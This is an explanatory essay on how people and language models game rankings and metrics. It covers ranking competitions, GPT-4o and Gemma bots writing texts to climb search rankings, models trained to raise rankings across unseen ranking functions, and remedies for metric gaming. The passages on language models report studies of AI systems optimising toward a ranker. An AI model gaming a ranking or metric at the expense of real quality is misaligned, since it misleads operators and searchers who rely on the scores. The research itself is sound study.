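On the live web, people edit pages for many reasons, so it is hard to tell which edits respond to a ranking. Researchers have therefore organised small competitions in which writers try to rank highly. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) had 52 students write texts of up to 150 words for 31 search queries, usually with five students competing for each. Over eight rounds, students saw the previous ranking and all the competing texts, then revised their own for course credit, without knowing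 how the ranking worked.

Writers whose texts lost copied the texts that had won. Among texts that lost at least four rounds before winning, features such as the share of query words moved steadily towards their values in earlier winning texts, whether they had started higher or lower. Raifer and colleagues then tried to predict which losing text would win next, using only how each text had changed and how close it had come to the last winner. Their best model had no information about how the ranking function used any feature, but it classified 88% of texts correctly, compared with 75% for calling every text a loser.

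The paper also explains why copying is sensible. Suppose an author believes that a feature has one best value, and that the score falls the further a text moves from it. If the winner has more of the feature than the author does, the author can rule out reducing it. Moving a little towards the winner is then the easiest change that might work, while the winner has no reason to change. The actual ranking function was more complicated, but the students behaved much as if it had this simple form.

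An operator could use this finding to look for pages that keep becoming more like whichever page ranks first. These changes aren't necessarily gaming, because the top page may contain something useful that the others lacked.

When competitors copy top results, they also spread the operator's mistakes. In *Driving the Herd*, Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2021) placed a text of their own at the top of some rankings, regardless of its score. Their choice of text could steer competitors towards one part of a topic, towards shorter texts or even towards irrelevant ones. For example, if a page about the flag ranked first for the query "barbados", writers could shift away from covering the island's tourist activities. A bad top result therefore does harm beyond its own visitors, and an operator should correct it before others copy it.

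Language models now compete in these contests too. *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (Bardas, Mordo and colleagues, 2025) entered two GPT-4o bots against students who didn't know about them. The bots saw past rankings but not the ranking function, and gained more places than the students on average. Independent graders found 80% of the bots' texts relevant, compared with 64% and 66% of the students' texts in the same contests. On quality, one bot scored higher than the students (91% to 73%) and the other scored lower (82% to 92.5%). The contests covered only 15 queries, but they show why an operator needs separate grades. An operator who saw only the ranks could not have told whether the bots were gaming the ranking or improving their texts.

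When language models compete only with one another, their texts become more alike. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, ran such contests for 30 rounds. With Google's Gemma model, only about half of the five texts in each contest were still distinct by the end. Telling models not to copy seemed to make the winning texts slightly worse in most rounds. Mordo and colleagues conclude that models reduce variety more than people do, but the direct comparison is weak. After seven rounds, students had 3.8 distinct texts out of four, and the models had 3.75 or 3.6. Every competitor in a contest also used the same model, which would make their texts similar anyway.

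Changing the ranking function may not stop models that have learned to raise a document's ranking. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, trained models on the results of ranking contests and found that they also did well under ranking functions not used in training. Real pages are harder to optimise than contest entries in one respect, because their owners usually want them to rank for many queries. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) found that ranking for many queries was harder under a neural ranking function than under one built from hand-chosen features.

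### Choosing a repair

An operator that finds gaming can add signals to the metric, even ones that track the goal less well than the original. Manheim gives the example of judging schools half on reading and half on arithmetic, which gives science and art a weight of zero. Even a crude measure of time spent on art would reduce the pressure to drop it. Extra signals work best when faking one makes another worse. For instance, adding a life story to a recipe page lengthens visits, but fewer readers may reach the ingredients. Testing pupils in more subjects won't help if they cheat on the tests. The operator also has to work out how people could game each new signal.

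Combining the signals into one score makes gaming harder, but it also makes it harder for designers to foresee how people will game the score. A combined figure can also mislead in other ways. For example, a school district can outscore its neighbour in every group of pupils and still have a lower average, because a larger share of its pupils come from groups that score low everywhere. The separate figures are therefore worth keeping.

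Limiting the reward is another option. Salespeople who get a bonus for reaching a target have less reason to steal credit or pester customers than those who earn more with every sale. But people may treat a limit as a target. When regulators capped airline crews' hours and required airlines to log them, airlines tried to bring crews as close to the cap as possible. A limit can also encourage complacency, as in climate schemes that gave no reason to cut emissions further once a target had been met. For a search engine, limiting the credit for fast pages would stop owners from removing useful pictures to save a tenth of a second, but pages could then bunch at the limit.

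People can judge qualities that counts don't measure. Programmers who rate one another's work, for example, are unlikely to reward code that a colleague wrote quickly and badly. Manheim objects that rating takes time from other work, that people may flatter their raters, and that colleagues may undermine one another if only some of them can be rewarded. No search engine could have people judge every page, so it makes sense to use human raters where mistakes matter most, such as the top results for medical questions.

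Operators can also publish the list of signals in advance but choose the weights after people have acted. They can then discount any signals that people have gamed, which gives people a reason not to game them. However, people get feedback late and may suspect the operator of choosing weights to suit its favourites. Manheim suggests fixing the signals and the procedure beforehand, leaving only the weights or exclusions for an uninvolved third party to decide. Choosing weights afterwards would suit a quarterly bonus for video creators, but not a search engine, which has to rank pages as soon as somebody types a query.

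Sometimes the best fix is to stop rewarding people for scoring well on a measure and use it only as a warning. Manheim compares such a measure to a noise from a car engine, which is seldom enough to diagnose the fault but is a good reason to look for one. He also advises operators to set a date to review whatever they choose, because behaviour will keep changing.

### When a cleaner metric brings more gaming

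*Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows that making a metric harder to game can increase or reduce gaming, depending on how scores turn into rewards. When scores set prices, such as wages or credit terms, making the metric partly harder to game increases gaming if gameable differences account for most of its variation, because the market's trust in the metric grows faster than the scope for gaming shrinks. When scores allot a fixed number of places by rank, the same improvement always reduces average gaming.

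A simple calculation, separate from their model, gives the same pattern. Suppose that

score = quality + *k* × faking

where *k* is how much one unit of faking adds to the score. Let quality and faking each have a variance of 1 and be unrelated. A buyer who pays for expected quality will then pay 1/(1 + *k*²) per point, so a unit of faking earns *k*/(1 + *k*²). In a contest for fixed places, what counts is how far a unit of faking moves someone relative to the spread of scores, which is *k*/√(1 + *k*²).

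| Points per unit of faking (*k*) | Price per point | Gain from faking when scores set prices | Gain when scores allot places | Gain when two signals allot places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

(The gains are in different units, so only changes down a column are meaningful.)

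When scores set prices, reducing *k* from 3 to 1 raises the return on faking from 0.30 to 0.50, because each point becomes worth five times as much. The return starts to fall only once *k* drops below 1. An operator that pays by score could avoid this increase by holding the price per point steady while it improves the metric.

Pages compete for a fixed number of places in search results, about ten on the first page, but search engines use many signals and give more weight to those they trust. The last column adds a second signal that nobody can fake, with an error as variable as quality itself, and sets both weights to predict quality as well as possible. With this second signal, reducing *k* from 3 to 1 almost doubles the gain from faking the first, even though the number of places is fixed. If Google made links somewhat harder to fake and relied on them more as a result, link sellers could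 end up with more business.

Payments to creators can follow either pattern. A platform uses prices if it sets each creator's rate by a quality score, and allots places if it gives bonuses to its top hundred creators. A flat rate of $2 per thousand views falls in between. The rate doesn't rise automatically when the view count becomes more accurate, but advertisers may pay more for views they trust, and some of that money may reach creators. The views come from a feed that ranks posts, so many creators face both kinds of incentive at once.

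### What stricter rules cost qualified people

Raising a threshold to keep out fakes also affects people who deserve to pass. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues define the social burden as the average cost to qualified people of getting accepted. In the pass-mark example, the burden is zero at a mark of 7 and a third of what acceptance is worth at a mark of 9. They prove that in their model any gain in the operator's accuracy comes with a higher burden, and that the burden can fall most heavily on groups who already find it harder to change their features. An operator that counts only its own errors will not detect this burden.

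The burden may also depend on how many operators there are. *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2026) models a large population of applicants and a small one of institutions, such as banks. Both applicants and institutions tend to copy whatever has worked for others like them. A strict institution accepts good applicants only if they spend resources on improving further. Bad outcomes for applicants became more common when there were fewer institutions, though not in every case. Making the classifier impossible to fool generally helped applicants but didn't always remove the harm. If the effect of having fewer institutions carries over to web search, where a few companies make most of the decisions, site owners are in a weak position.

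Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that, within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, the rules that look best when people are assumed to be perfectly rational impose the greatest burden. The assumption also makes predictions fragile. Researchers often look for a stable rule, which is already the best response to the behaviour it causes, so retraining wouldn't change it. In the standard model, such rules no longer exist if even a small share of people don't respond in a perfectly strategic way. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which people respond imperfectly, and find that its best rules impose a lower burden.

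The pass-mark example shows how much the assumption can matter. A mark of 9 is ideal if everyone fakes whenever they gain from it. If half the entrants never fake, a mark of 9 wrongly rejects the honest ones between 7 and 9, who make up 10% of all entrants, while a mark of 7 wrongly accepts the fakers between 5 and 7, who are also 10%. The higher mark is then no more accurate, and qualified entrants below 9 must fake or fail.
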